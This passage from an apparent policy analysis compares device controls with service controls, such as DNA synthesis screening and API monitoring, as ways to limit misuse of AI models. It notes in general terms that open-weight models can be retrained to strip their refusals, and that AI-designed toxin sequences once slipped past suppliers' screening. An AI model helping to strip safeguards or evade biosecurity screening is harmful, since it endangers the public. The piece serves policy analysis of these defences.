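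Two bills, one in each chamber of Congress, would go further. NTI wants lawmakers to combine them so that every supplier selling to US customers has to screen, whoever the buyer is. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter the Foundation for American Innovation helped organise, called for such a law in June. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it. They had little to lose by asking for rules on another industry, but leaders of American DNA companies signed too, and a responsible DNA company has good reason to want a law that binds its competitors.

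*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that scientists who welcomed the November policy also pointed out its limits. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt, one of the researchers behind the influenza test, thought some technical requirements were still too loose. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only within the United States.

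Foreign suppliers matter because Chinese companies, which the influenza test did not include, have an estimated 40% of the world market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could still spread abroad, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet them. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

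### When somebody shares a workaround

The DVD and graphics card cases support the view that a control on equipment that users own restrains casual users until one skilled person publishes a way around it. Once Johansen's program and NiceHash's software were available to download, people could bypass the controls without having to solve the difficult technical problems themselves.

Trained refusals in open-weight models have followed the same pattern but failed faster. The DVD lock lasted about three years and NVIDIA's stronger limit about one, but other developers can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals and publish the result soon after the original comes out. Operators don't even need a workaround to avoid a sandbox, because they can choose not to install it.

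The drone cases fit less well. DJI's geofencing ended because the company lost interest in it. Modifications had been on sale for years, but most owners had apparently ignored them. Remote ID was weak mainly because the police could not look up the owners. Making the drones harder to modify would have made little difference in either case. A regulator who wants controls in AI chips would therefore need a law requiring manufacturers to maintain them, and enough staff to act on what the chips report.

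Courts could not remove the DVD program from the internet, but they kept convenient copying products out of shops, which the technology alone had not done. A similar law could stop reputable companies from selling models with the safeguards removed. It would probably reduce careless use but barely affect a criminal group.

### Few suppliers, all of them bound

One clear advantage of controls on services is that the customer cannot delete them. Whether they work better in practice depends on what else customers can use. Half of the time in the study by Brown and colleagues was spent on sites that ignored the law, and the 36 DNA companies that shipped influenza fragments were competing with firms that might have asked even fewer questions.

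A small number of suppliers is not enough by itself to make enforcement work. Pornhub, XVideos and XNXX together had about half of the market, so regulators had only a few companies to deal with, but two of the three ignored them. Danaher and colleagues found something similar in a study of British court orders against film-piracy sites. Blocking one dominant site in 2012 mostly sent its users to other piracy sites and did not increase the use of legal ones. After courts blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014, the affected users used paid services more often.

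Money laundering is the clearest exception, since nearly all banks have a legal duty to help prevent it and criminals still keep almost all of their money. Universal rules may work less well here than against piracy because banks can seldom identify a criminal payment, whereas courts can easily identify a piracy site. Such rules help only if the supplier can recognise what it must refuse.

By this standard, API monitoring looks moderately promising for hosted models, because there are few leading providers and they can read what customers ask for. Requiring every hosting company to monitor its customers would stop more people than requiring only half of them to do so. But the most determined users could still switch to a private copy of a model, just as visitors could still use VPNs if every adult site were made to comply.

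### Why DNA screening matters most for private copies

DNA screening has several features that the other service controls lack. A private copy of a model cannot replace the supplier, because the customer needs a physical substance. Hiding one's location does not help much, because the company has to deliver a parcel to somebody. The company can also examine the product itself instead of relying on the customer's explanation. Edison and colleagues say that free software can already detect regulated sequences reliably with very few false alarms, which would spare companies the large number of alerts that banks have to handle.

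Most importantly, the check is the same whatever model the customer used, so the company does not need to know whether the instructions came from a closed model, a retrained copy of GLM-5.2 or a textbook. Someone who has stolen a model, or removed every safeguard from a downloaded one, still has to place an order that a company can refuse.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that sell DNA to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to the companies that screen, about 72% of all companies would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9) and 28% would not. A customer refused by one company might then find another that fills the order, so it is very important that companies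 report suspicious orders as well as refuse them. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from learning which companies are lax, and to keep DNA cheap and easy for honest researchers to buy.

AI could weaken screening. In 2025, Microsoft found that AI-designed sequences for toxic proteins could pass suppliers' checks, according to Scientific American. Software makers quickly released patches that reduced the problem. Like antivirus software, screening will need repeated updates that suppliers must install. This is easier to enforce for dozens of companies than for millions of computer owners.

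Benchtop synthesisers are a more serious challenge because they let a laboratory make DNA on equipment it owns, which has all the weaknesses of DVD players and graphics cards. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not approved, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gronvall worries about the many machines already in laboratories. For these, the policy only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks. If benchtop machines become cheap and common before the rules are in place, DNA screening could lose its main advantage, which is that customers have to order DNA from a service.

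Gronvall also warns that there are other routes to a dangerous pathogen. She wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic. A state with its own laboratories would not need a commercial supplier.

Hacking has no close equivalent to the DNA company. An attacker with a private copy of a model needs an internet connection and a vulnerable target, and no supplier inspects the attack before it arrives. If a law required DNA screening for every customer, the screening could justify somewhat more openness with models whose main danger is biological, but not with models that can break into computers.
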